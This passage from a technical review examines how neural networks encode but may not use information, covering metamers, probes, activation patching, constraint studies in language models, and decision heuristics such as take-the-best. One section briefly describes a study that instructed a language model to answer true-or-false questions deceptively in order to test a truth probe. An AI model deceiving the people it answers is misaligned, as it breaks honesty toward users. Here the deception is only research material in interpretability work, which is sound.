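Random guessing among ten digits is wrong 90% of the time, so the ResNet had learned very little about the digits in the texture version. The new training method adds a second classifier that learns to predict the label from the unused numbers, and adjusts the network so that this classifier fails. This forces information about the label into the numbers that the network uses. The method lowered the errors considerably, but the network still got more than a third of the digits wrong when one pixel was missing.

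Adversarial training can make excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to changes that alter what an image shows without altering the network's answer. Adversarial training pushes a network to give the same answer to every image within a set distance of a training example. If a change within that distance can turn one digit into another, the network learns to ignore that change. This is compatible with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise, because metamers that start from noise usually lie much further away, where the same training can have a different effect.

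### Searching for the most different input

Making metamers does not show how far an input could change before the response changed. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a type of cell in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. A simulated cell of this type kept its response above 80% of its maximum for every position of the bands, but when the researchers searched six times for an image that excited it strongly, four of the searches ended at the same best image.

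They therefore searched for a set of images that all excite a unit strongly, while making the two most similar images in the set as different as possible. In one layer of VGG-19, a standard image network, this made the images at least twice as different for every unit, and up to 100 times as different for some, while the unit kept at least 90% of its response. Units in an untrained network kept their response across much less variation, so the network had learned most of this tolerance.

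*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to the units that represent a network's final categories. Its method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, uses an evolutionary algorithm to find an image that differs as much as possible from a reference image while keeping one unit's response close to its original value. It can measure the difference in pixels or in the activity of a layer inside the network. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and maximising it in a late layer changed viewpoint or the number of objects.

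The images found by maximising pixel differences were further from their reference images than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other, but the units' responses also fell by an average of 34%. The method holds only one category's response steady, so another category's response could exceed it. A large pixel difference therefore does not prove that the network would give both images the same answer.

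Tausani and colleagues also compared their images with metamers. The table gives the accuracy of other standard networks on images made from a standard ResNet-50. With 12 categories, guessing would give 8% accuracy.

| Layer used to make the image | Metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze images |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99.9% | 39.7% |
| Middle layer | 93.9% | 47.6% |
| Late layer | 31.0% | 77.9% |

The layer's opposite roles in the two methods help explain the opposite trends. A metamer has to match the photograph in the chosen layer, so a metamer made at the pixel level is nearly a copy, whereas Stretch-and-Squeeze makes the image as different as possible in the chosen layer. Stretch-and-Squeeze images also come from a generator trained on natural pictures, which keeps them from turning into noise.

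Tausani and colleagues argue that metamers cover a much narrower neighbourhood of the original image. Their evidence is weak, because they seem to have measured distance in the layer where metamers are designed to match their originals. Even there, late-layer metamers of the standard network were 93% as far from their originals as two photographs of the same category are from each other. That suggests a poor match, which makes the low accuracy of 31% harder to interpret.

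Researchers can also look for what several networks ignore together. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted each image for one network after another, in repeated rounds, so that all of the networks represented it approximately as they did the original photograph. If much of what one network ignores is peculiar to that network, matching the image across several should preserve more of the object. This happened with groups of convolutional networks, whose late-stage metamers remained recognisable to other networks. In earlier experiments, accuracy on late-stage metamers had usually been below 20%.

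The approach worked less well for vision transformers, a newer design that combines information from all over the image. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise. Lukas and colleagues tested recognition with networks, not with people. This is a reasonable substitute because Feather and colleagues had earlier found a strong correlation between recognition by networks and by people, but people might do better on natural-looking images that networks fail to recognise.

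### Why the methods disagree

Three small functions show why attribution scores, sufficient reasons and metamers can lead to different conclusions about the same decision. Each function takes two cues, which can have any value from 0 upwards, and the decision is "yes" if the output is at least 1. Suppose both cues are 1. The Shapley values in the table use 0 for an unknown cue.

| Output | Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | Minimal sufficient reasons | Other inputs with the same output |
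|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 and 0 | x₁ | (1, 0) and (1, 5) |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 0.5 and 0.5 | x₁ alone, or x₂ alone | (1, 0) and (0.3, 1) |
| average of x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | x₁ and x₂ together | (1.5, 0.5) and (0, 2) |

The maximum and the average have identical Shapley values, although the maximum needs only one of the cues and the average needs both. The average also shows how easily metamers can mislead. It gives the same output for the inputs (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), so it ignores the difference between them. But it ignores neither cue, because changing either one alone changes the output.

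A metamer made from noise differs from the photograph it matches in thousands of pixels, and the effects of those changes may cancel out. An unrecognisable metamer therefore shows that a network responds alike to a cat and to a particular pattern of noise, but not that it would give the same answer if only the cat's shape changed. Shape could strongly affect the network's response to every ordinary photograph, and noise with the right statistics could still reproduce that effect.

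Metamers also reveal only some of the differences that a network ignores. Each search ends at one image, and Feather and colleagues note that repeated searches are not guaranteed to sample all possible metamers evenly. For max(x₁, x₂), a search might return (1, 0) every time and never reveal that x₁ could have varied instead. Searching for a diverse set, as Cadena and colleagues did, reduces this problem but cannot prove that the set is complete. Passing the test also means little, because a system that copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers.

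Researchers also have to choose how natural the images should be. Noise-like metamers are very unlike the network's training images, so they may reveal nothing about its everyday mistakes. When Feather and colleagues required the images to be smooth, people recognised them more often, but the images then reflected the requirement as well as the network. The generator in Stretch-and-Squeeze has the same effect. Such limits make a search more likely to find differences that occur in practice, but less informative about the network itself. With or without them, researchers can test a suspected cue by changing it alone in ordinary images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they removed the tag from the horse pictures.

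## Information a network holds but does not use

Researchers check whether a network still encodes a cue that has no effect on its decision by using a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from the network's internal activity. To find out whether the network uses that information, they have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model encodes the constraint that a car has to be at its destination. The researcher collects prompts and labels each one 1 if the constraint applies and 0 if it does not. They run the model on every prompt without changing its parameters and record the activity at one layer. Researchers often record the activity for the last token (a word or part of a word), because the model generates its answer from there. This gives a list of numbers, h, for each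 prompt.

A typical probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability:

probability that the constraint applies = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of weights, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b. The researcher tests the probe on prompts held back from training and repeats the procedure at other layers. The weights also define the direction in which moving the activity raises the probe's estimate fastest.

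High probe accuracy means that a simple formula can recover the property from the network's activity, but the rest of the network may not apply such a formula. The weights in later layers may give the direction the probe reads no influence on the answer.

A network can hold far more information than it needs for a given answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed vision-language models pictures of coloured shapes and asked for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was present. Linear probes on the models' internal activity could recover almost everything the researchers tested for, including the colours of objects that the question did not mention. Probes on the scores for "yes" and "no" alone recovered mainly things that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. The colours of background objects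 therefore seem to have had little influence on that answer, though the same model might need them for another question.

### What controls for probes can rule out

A flexible probe with enough inputs can learn labels that the network does not encode in any meaningful way. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this, and Truong (2026) summarises the method in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. The researcher gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. The researcher then subtracts this probe's accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels.

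The difference in a probe's accuracy between the real task and a control task with random labels can be too crude a measure. In an example that Truong cites from Voita and Titov (2020), accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task. Description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, differed much more. It was 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones, so the real property was much easier to extract.

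In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend using simple probes where possible and comparing them with probes on random activity. They cite evidence that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even an untrained network appear to carry out any computation the researcher has in mind.

None of these controls can show whether a probe is detecting the property of interest or another property that accompanies it. If the prompts with a constraint all mention a car and the others do not, an accurate probe may be detecting the word "car". The network encodes that word, so the probe would pass a control task. Researchers need better prompts to rule this out, such as pairs that differ in one fact. They can also check whether a classifier given only the words does equally well.

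### Removing a direction

A more direct test of use is to subtract the part of the activity that lies along the probe's direction:

h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Here, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. After the subtraction, w·h̃ is always 0, so the probe gives the same output for every input.

For example, suppose a network for the star-and-moon pictures holds just two numbers, one for location and one for shape, and decides by the sign of the location number. Both numbers are usually positive for stars and negative for moons, with some random variation. Because location and shape always agree in the training pictures, a probe for shape gives the two numbers equal weight, so w = (1, 1). For a picture with h = (1, 3), w·h is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the researcher subtracts (4 / 2) × (1, 1), which leaves (−1, 1).

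The location number has gone from 1 to −1, so the network now answers "moon". A researcher might conclude that the network uses shape, when it uses only location. A researcher might also wrongly conclude that a network ignores shape. If the network held two copies of the shape and used only the second to decide, removing the first would not change its answer.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues developed a systematic method of removal called amnesic probing. Removing one direction may leave the same information in others, so they repeatedly trained a new probe on what was left and removed its direction too. Then they measured how much worse the network did at its task. They concluded that a probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

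Removing any direction can do some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Removing 100 random directions from a space of 1,000 takes away a tenth of the activity's squared length on average. This control is imperfect because the directions that probes find may carry more of the activity than random ones do, so removing them could do more damage even if the property itself did not matter.

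An unchanged result is also inconclusive. Barez and colleagues warn that the network may hold the information in another form, as the chest X-ray models did with patients' sex, or reach the same answer in another way.

### Probe directions and the features that drive answers

Researchers can also add a probe's direction to the network's activity and see whether the answer shifts as expected. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested this on six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public copies saved during training. After 1,000 training steps, probes could detect the target property in every size with an AUC of at least 0.99. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage, adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding random directions. Four of the exceptions, all early in training, shifted the answer the wrong way. The fifth shifted it the right way,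 but about two of 48 results would pass the cut-off of two standard deviations by chance.

These results do not show that the models ignored the property. By the end of training, the largest model's answer scores predicted the correct label with an AUC of 0.909, so the information was reaching the output by some route, even though adding the probe's direction was not an effective way to influence the output.

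One possible reason is that a probe's direction combines features that drive the answer with others that only accompany them. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality* using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activity into a sum of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe for truth. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and then by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False".

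Of the 100 features closest to the probe's direction, only 12 were also among the 100 most influential, though chance would produce fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then removed features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed, 16 features | Answers changed, average of five resamples | Answers changed, new statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13.0% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
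| High in the probe ranking only | 6.1% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Features that ranked high only for the probe affected the answers less than features that ranked high in both rankings, but shifted the probe's output about five times as much. On new statements, however, they changed answers more than two-thirds as often, so the two groups differ in degree.

The ranking method explains some of the gap, because a feature's alignment with the probe does not reflect how active the feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues instead selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output, removing them changed 17.6% of answers. A probe can therefore help researchers find influential features, but they still have to intervene to confirm the influence.

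### Activation patching

Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a network into another. The researcher runs the network on a source input and saves its activity. They run it again on a target input, replace the activity at a chosen layer and token with the saved values, and let the remaining layers run. If the output moves towards the source's output, the copied activity can influence the decision. The researcher can replace the token's whole activity or only the part along a probe's direction. Replacing only that part is a more specific test of the property the probe detects.

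Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with linear probes in a vision transformer that counted black squares and rectangles. This kind of network has one token for each patch of the image and a summary token from which it produces the answer. For patching, Huang and Chang copied tokens between paired images with different numbers of objects. They trained the probes to read the total count.

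| Token | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of copying the token |
|---|---|---|
| Object, early layers | low | an added object raises the count |
| Object, middle layers | moderate | the answer moves towards the source image's count |
| Object, final layers | above 90% | none |
| Summary, middle layers | above 90% | none |
| Summary, final layers | high | the answer changes to the source image's count |

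For the result in the second row, Huang and Chang copied a square's token from an image with two objects onto the same square in an image with one. The square was identical in both images, but the network's answer changed from one to two. The token must therefore have contained information about the rest of the image, although the probe could not read the count from it accurately.

The probes may have underestimated what the middle-layer tokens contained, because they were trained on only 750 images and each token has 768 numbers. But patching also suggests that the tokens held only a rough count. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image with one, the answer rose to two but never reached three.

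The final-layer object tokens are a less striking case of unused information, because the network answers from the summary token and the object tokens cannot affect the answer once the last layer has finished. The middle-layer summary token is more informative. It contained the count, and the network later answered from the same token, but copying it had no effect. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers were still adding information from the object tokens, which could override the copied count. Patching activity at one place can therefore have no effect even though the network uses the same information elsewhere.

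### The four-condition study

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) combined probes and patching to study hidden constraints such as the one in the car-wash question. They wrote four versions of each of 100 scenarios: active and removed versions (as in the paired tests), an explicit version that states the constraint, and a control version with a neutral sentence of similar length. They tested two open-weight models against four conditions.

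| Condition | Test | Required result | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | accuracy of a probe at distinguishing active from removed versions | above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry | difference in the probe's accuracy between the two versions | at most 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Routing | correlation of the probe's output with the preference for the correct answer | above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
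| Repair, active versions | change in that preference after patching from the explicit version | above 1 nat | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Repair, removed versions | change after the same patch | at most 1 nat either way | −0.84 | +0.03 |

Each nat, a unit on the natural logarithmic scale, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised the average preference for the correct answer from 1.40 to 7.78 nats, or from odds of about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the preference fell from 0.49 to 0.42 nats. Li and colleagues conclude that both models hold information about the constraint, that neither uses it much by default, and that in GPT-OSS-20B even the patched information has no effect on the decision.

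The symmetry condition adds little to the knowledge condition, because a probe trained on equal numbers of active and removed prompts will tend to make similar numbers of errors on each. The routing condition has a more serious problem, because the correlation between the probe's output and the preference for the correct answer could be close to zero across the two versions even for a model that handles the constraint perfectly. The probe's output would be high on active prompts and low on removed ones, but the preference would be high on both.

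A low correlation is better evidence of a failure if Li and colleagues measured the preference for the constraint's action or used only active prompts, but they do not say whether they did either. The average preference before patching was positive for both versions in both models, which suggests that "correct" meant a different action in each version. The threshold also matters less than it appears to, because GPT-OSS-20B narrowly passed it at its best layer with a correlation of 0.302, which Li and colleagues describe as below 0.30.

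The patch had a large effect on Qwen3-14B, but "repair" may be the wrong word for it. Without the patch, the model already favored the correct answer on average and answered 76.2% of the active versions correctly. The increase in that average doesn't show how many wrong answers became right.

It is also unclear what the patch copied. Li and colleagues replaced the last token's entire activity at layer 27 of 40, where the model may already have encoded its answer. But if the patch had copied either the answer "drive" or the information that the car has to be there, the model should also have moved strongly towards driving in the removed versions, and it moved only slightly. Li and colleagues count this small change as a success, although neither explanation predicts it.

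Further controls could help. The paper mentions shuffling the source prompts and testing other layers and tokens, but the appendix it cites for these controls describes only how the researchers carried out the patch. Shuffling the sources would mean copying from the explicit version of an unrelated scenario. If that worked equally well, the patch would be carrying something general, such as a tendency to choose the more cautious option, rather than the particular constraint.

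### Constraint or wording?

The knowledge condition depends on the active and removed versions differing only in the constraint. Li and colleagues call their scenarios CORE100, almost the same name that *The Model Says Walk* uses for its validated pairs, but the items seem to come from the older benchmark with looser rewrites. They collected answers from commercial models in May 2026, whereas the validated pairs were new to every model when researchers tested them in July. The accuracy figures also match the older benchmark. The table gives accuracy on the active versions, then on the removed versions.

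| Model | Four-condition study | Older benchmark | Validated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% and 60% | 89% and 63% | 100% and 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% and 79% | 84% and 78% | 92% and 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69% and 87% | 71% and 87% | 87% and 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% and 51% | 81% and 52% | 80% and 61% |

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues audited 100 of the older rewrites, and only four met their standard for a minimal pair. Turning an original into its rewrite took 17.8 token changes on average, compared with 2.8 in the validated pairs. A probe could therefore reach high accuracy by detecting differences in wording, such as phrases common in rewritten errands.

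The researchers kept all four versions of a scenario together when they divided the data, so the probe was never tested on another version of a scenario from its training set. But it could still have learned a style that many rewrites share. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe was already 82.0% accurate at layer 2 and 87.5% at layer 4, and it hardly improved after that. The model seems less likely to have worked out an unstated constraint that early than to have picked up features of the wording. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose more gradually, from 80.0% at layer 3 to 94.5% at layer 27, which fits an inference across several layers somewhat better.

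The study's prompting results have a separate weakness. Li and colleagues tested four kinds of instruction on ten models, and accuracy on the removed versions fell by 28 to 65 percentage points in every case. They suggest that the instructions make models mention the constraint whether or not it applies, but similar instructions mostly had small effects on the validated pairs. Grading errors may explain part of the drop. The study used the same grading model as the older benchmark, and people who rechecked that benchmark agreed with the grader less often on removed versions (75–87%) than on other items (89–97%). One of the study's accuracy figures, for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, is below zero. These problems do not affect the patching results, which come directly from the models' probabilities.

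### What the null patch in GPT-OSS-20B can show

The GPT-OSS-20B experiment patched one token at one layer. Later layers could still get information about the car from other tokens in the original prompt, much as later layers in the counting network seem to have overridden a copied count. The researchers chose layer 20 of 24 because the probe's accuracy peaked there, but it was equally accurate at layer 7, and patching that early might have had a different effect. They acknowledge that patching several layers might work where patching one did not.

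The study also lacks a baseline for how large the effect could have been. Patching normally moves an answer towards the source prompt's answer, so the researchers needed to measure how strongly GPT-OSS-20B preferred the correct answer in the explicit version. If that preference was also about 0.4 nats, a patch that copied everything relevant would have had almost no effect. Large changes in opposite directions can also average out to nearly zero.

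GPT-OSS-20B's ordinary answers are better evidence, and they suggest that it does use the constraint. It was right on 76.5% of the versions where the constraint was active and 86.8% of those where it was removed. If every error on the removed versions was a choice of the constraint's action, the model chose that action 76.5% of the time when the constraint applied and 13.2% of the time when it did not. Its selectivity would then be about 0.63, compared with 0 for a model that ignored the difference between the versions. The same calculation gives 0.53 for Qwen3-14B, so GPT-OSS-20B responded more to the difference, even though the study presents it as the clearest case of unused knowledge.

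In the car-wash experiment, the goal of washing a car also lowered GPT-OSS-20B's preference for walking, by an average of 2.0 nats. The model could be responding to the wording in both cases, but the probe could also be detecting the wording. Either way, GPT-OSS-20B uses at least some of what distinguishes the versions. For the questions it gets wrong, the information is therefore better described as "used but outweighed" than as "encoded but unused".

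### Evidence for "encoded but unused"

To show that a network encodes a cue, a researcher should train a probe on some pairs of inputs that differ only in that cue and test it on other such pairs. The probe should do better than a classifier that sees only the words, and it should still work when the wording changes. Researchers have not yet done this for hidden constraints. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues describe probing and patching on minimal pairs like theirs as a natural next step.

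The best evidence of whether a network uses a cue comes from comparing its outputs on pairs of inputs in which the cue differs. Every route through the network begins at the input, so if changing the cue leaves the output probabilities the same, the cue had no net effect on that decision. If the probabilities change, even when the answer does not, the network used the cue or something that changed with it. This holds even if patching the network's internal activations had no effect.

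If the probabilities stay the same, the network may still use the cue, because other cues may make it redundant or two routes may have cancelled out. The researcher should then change the cues that could stand in for it, and patch many layers and tokens, separately and together. Input pairs of equal length make patching easier because their tokens line up. They also allow a simple check, since copying every token's activity at one layer should reproduce the source input's output exactly.

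A researcher who reports a null result should also state how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Truong, who studied a different question about networks in training, added artificial signals of known strength to the data to find out how strong a signal had to be for the analysis to detect it. A researcher could similarly test a patch by applying it to a cue the network is known to use. "Unused" would then mean that the cue changes the odds of a particular decision by less than a stated amount, over a stated range of inputs.

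## Simple decision rules from psychology and when ignoring cues helps

Psychologists have studied decision rules that ignore most of the available cues and still predict well, sometimes better than rules that use every cue. Their work defines exactly what it means to decide by one cue and partly explains when doing so helps.

### Three rules for choosing between two options

Most of these rules choose which of two options ranks higher on some quantity, such as which of two towns has more inhabitants. Each cue is a yes-or-no fact about a town, and it separates the options if it is true of only one of them. Gigerenzer and Brighton define a cue's validity as:

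validity = pairs in which the cue favours the right option / pairs in which the cue separates the options

Suppose that in 40 pairs of towns, exactly one town in each pair has a university, and that it is the larger town in 32 of them. The university cue then has a validity of 0.8. Pairs in which both towns or neither have a university do not count, so a cue can have a high validity and still be useless for most comparisons. Validity is also calculated for each cue separately, so if universities and airports nearly always occur together, their validities reflect mostly the same information.

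A complete rule has three parts. The search rule gives the order in which to check the cues, the stopping rule determines when to stop checking, and the decision rule turns the result into a choice.

For example, suppose having a top-division football team has a validity of 0.9, having a university 0.8 and having a mainline station 0.7. Town A has only the team, and town B has the university and the station. The weighted-additive rule also needs a weight for each cue. One simple choice is 2 × validity − 1, which gives these cues weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and would give 0 to a cue no better than a coin toss.

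| Rule | Search rule | Stopping rule | Decision rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | highest validity first | stop at the first cue that separates the options | choose the option that this cue favours | A, because of the team |
| Tallying | any order | stop after the last cue | choose the option that more cues favour | B, by 2 to 1 |
| Weighted-additive | any order | stop after the last cue | choose the option with the larger weighted sum | B, by 1.0 to 0.8 |

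Take-the-best ignores the university and the station. Tallying counts all the cues but ignores differences in their validity. With these weights, even the weighted-additive rule ignores overlap between cues. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, accounts for overlap by choosing the weights that together fit the training data best.

### Weights that reproduce take-the-best

If the weights are 4, 2 and 1 instead, town A wins by 4 to 3, and the weighted-additive rule agrees with take-the-best. The two rules agree for every possible pair of towns because the team's weight of 4 is greater than the other two cues' combined weight of 3, and the university's weight of 2 is greater than the station's weight of 1.

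The same holds for any number of yes-or-no cues if each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it. This condition is also necessary, because if a cue's weight is too small, the two rules can disagree when that cue favours one option and all the later cues favour the other. With ten cues, the first weight must be more than 256 times the last.

We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether a person or a network stopped at the first useful cue or added up all the cues with steep weights. In the terms used for the star-and-moon networks, the weaker cues might be unused or merely outweighed. If they were outweighed, they would still change the size of the weighted sum. A leads by 1 in this example but would lead by 7 if all three cues favoured it.

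The equivalence also depends on the cues being yes-or-no facts. If they vary by degree, a large difference on the second cue can outweigh a tiny difference on the first. Take-the-best, by contrast, would decide nearly every pair on the first cue, because two options almost always differ slightly on a continuous cue. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) describes a version that learns how large a difference must be before it counts. The learned thresholds considerably improved accuracy on data about cars' fuel consumption, but slightly lowered it on two of the three other data sets.

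### Less-is-more effects

A less-is-more effect is a case in which using more information makes predictions worse, even if the information takes no effort or money to get. Many researchers have assumed instead that simple rules save effort but reduce accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a 1999 study by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein that compared prediction methods on 20 data sets. One task was to choose which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from part of the data and then predicted the rest.

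Regression fitted the training data best, but on average both take-the-best and tallying predicted new cases more accurately. Take-the-best checked an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two methods used 7.7. Experienced decision theorists who were asked to guess the result beforehand typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

In 2003, Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with more flexible methods, including a small neural network, at choosing the larger of two cities. Take-the-best matched or beat these methods with training sets of up to 40% of the cities, but lost with larger ones. Their test set included the training cities, which favoured methods that had memorised them. When Brighton tested only on new cities in 2006, take-the-best won at every training size.

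The usual explanation divides the error of a learning method into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the true pattern and the average of what the method would learn from many different samples. Variance is how much the learned pattern would change from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove.

For example, suppose the first of two cues should have a weight 1 unit larger than the second. Tallying always sets this difference to 0, so its estimate has a squared bias of 1 and no variance. Regression's estimate is unbiased, but in a small sample it might have a variance of 2, which makes its mean squared error twice that of tallying. With ten times as much data, the variance falls to 0.2, and regression has a fifth of the error of tallying.

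Parpart, Jones and Love reanalysed one of the 20 data sets, in which the task is to choose the more expensive of two houses. Take-the-best beat regression after training on 20 pairs of houses but lost to it after training on 100.

The variance of take-the-best depends partly on its search rule. One version recalculates each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. This accounts for overlap between cues and fits the training data better, but each new calculation uses fewer pairs. In the city task, this version predicted worse than ordinary take-the-best and about as well as the complex methods.

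Ignoring overlap between cues can also make predictions worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues whose importance fell steeply, so that take-the-best had no bias. The version that accounts for overlap still predicted better because its variance was lower, so a steep ordering of the cues does not guarantee that take-the-best will beat its rivals. In a second environment, where the cues were all highly valid but differed in how often they separated the options, ordinary take-the-best predicted better.

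### Heuristics as limits of Bayesian inference

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) accept in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that heuristics can beat regression, but argue that ignoring information is never the best solution. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a judgment of how plausible different weights are before any data come in, and then updates it. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior, so it relies too heavily on small samples.

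In the two-cue example, a learner could also shrink the estimated difference by multiplying it by a number c between 0 and 1. The error is then (1 − c)² + c² × variance.

| Treatment of the estimated difference | Error with the small sample | Error with ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| ignored, as in tallying | 1 | 1 |
| reduced to a third | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| reduced to five sixths | 1.42 | 0.17 |
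| used in full, as in regression | 2 | 0.2 |

Reducing the estimate to a third is best for the small sample, and to five sixths for the large one. Some amount of shrinking always beats both keeping the full estimate and ignoring the difference, but the wrong amount can be worse than ignoring it.

For tallying, Parpart and colleagues assume that the learner knows the direction of each cue, for instance that a university is never a sign of a smaller town. The prior for each weight is half of a bell curve that starts at zero and has a spread of η, so a smaller η means a stronger belief that the weights are small. The proof measures each weight in units of η:

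u = w / η

The prior for u does not depend on η. The data affect the weights through the weighted sum of the cues, which equals η times the sum calculated with u. As η approaches zero, the data therefore lose all influence, and every u keeps its prior average of √(2/π), or about 0.8. All the weights are then equal because the prior is the same for every cue, not because the data showed the cues to be equally good. With equal weights, the learner decides by tallying.

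Parpart and colleagues derive take-the-best from a different model, which makes a separate prediction for each cue and can initially use all the cues in every prediction. A prior then penalises each prediction's use of any cue but its own. As the penalty grows without limit, each cue's weight becomes 2 × validity − 1 in its own prediction and 0 in the others. Adding a decision rule that follows the strongest prediction reproduces take-the-best, while a majority vote among the same predictions reproduces tallying.

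The infinitely strong prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores overlap between cues. Take-the-best ignores the weaker cues because of the added decision rule, not the prior. The proof explains tallying more completely.

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the same 20 data sets, training on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. With the smaller training sets, take-the-best beat ordinary regression on 18 data sets and tallying beat it on 11, so the less-is-more effect did occur. But a prior of intermediate strength did best on all 20. When they supplied the direction of each cue, even regression without a strong prior beat tallying. This suggests regression often loses on small samples because it gets the direction of some cues wrong.

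One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers used the test pairs to pick the best of about 20 strengths and gave no way to choose it in advance. A learner with only ten pairs might choose badly and do worse than tallying, as in the table. However, the best strength was roughly the same for all three training sizes, so a learner could perhaps set it from experience with similar problems. The results are strong evidence that a method better than either heuristic exists, but weaker evidence that a learner with little data could find it.

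### Free energy heuristics

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) gives a different reason to stop early, which would apply even if thinking took no time or effort. The argument uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy. Expected free energy is a score that combines how well the agent expects things to turn out with how its beliefs will change.

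In Bogdan's model, the agent is unsure of a number called the precision, which scales the reliability of its prior beliefs and of all its cues. Each new cue tells the agent something about the world and something about the precision. The model counts what the agent learns about the world as a benefit and the change in its beliefs about the precision as a cost:

net benefit of a cue = information about the world − change in beliefs about the precision

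Later cues add less and less information, so the harm of using another cue can eventually exceed the benefit. By the theorem, this happens before the cues run out if the agent's uncertainty about the precision is above a threshold. Below the threshold, the agent should use every cue. In a numerical check with 30 cues, the best stopping point moved from the last cue to the fifth as the variance of the precision rose from 0.05 to 2.

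The theorem assumes normal distributions for the world and the cues and a gamma distribution for the precision, and it holds on average, not for every sequence of cues. Its most important assumption is that it penalises learning about the precision, although finding out how reliable one's evidence is would ordinarily help. Bogdan acknowledges that the result would not hold for an agent that maximised expected utility, so the theorem does not refute Parpart's argument that using all the information leads to better predictions.

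The link to take-the-best is also weaker than it appears. In a simpler model with yes-or-no cues, which is closer to take-the-best's setting, stopping after exactly one cue was the best policy in only 40 of 1,875 combinations of settings. Under a second theorem, the agent always makes the same choice as take-the-best if each cue's log odds, log(validity / (1 − validity)), exceed the sum of the log odds of all later cues. This is again the condition for steep weights, and when it holds, an agent that uses every cue also makes the same choice as take-the-best, so the agreement is not evidence for stopping early. The condition narrowly fails in the town example, because the log odds are 2.20 for the team and 2.23 for the university and station together.

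Bogdan also tested seven language models and treated each written reasoning step as a cue. The models answered 31 questions that Bogdan considered unanswerable, such as long-range forecasts and questions about invented things, and 14 control questions about arithmetic or probability. For the unanswerable questions, only "cannot be determined" counted as correct.

| Instruction | Correct on unanswerable questions |
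|---|---|
| answer directly | 77.1% |
| at most three steps | 66.5% |
| about seven steps | 64.7% |
| about fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| as many steps as the model likes | 62.1% |

Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy on the control questions by only 1.7 percentage points. The effect on unanswerable questions was clear in three Qwen2.5 models, uncertain in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral 7B, and reversed in Phi-3.5. When Bogdan allowed the effect of reasoning to vary by question, the probability that it was harmful fell to 0.935, just short of the study's threshold of 0.95. The models tested are well behind current ones, and none was built specifically for long reasoning.

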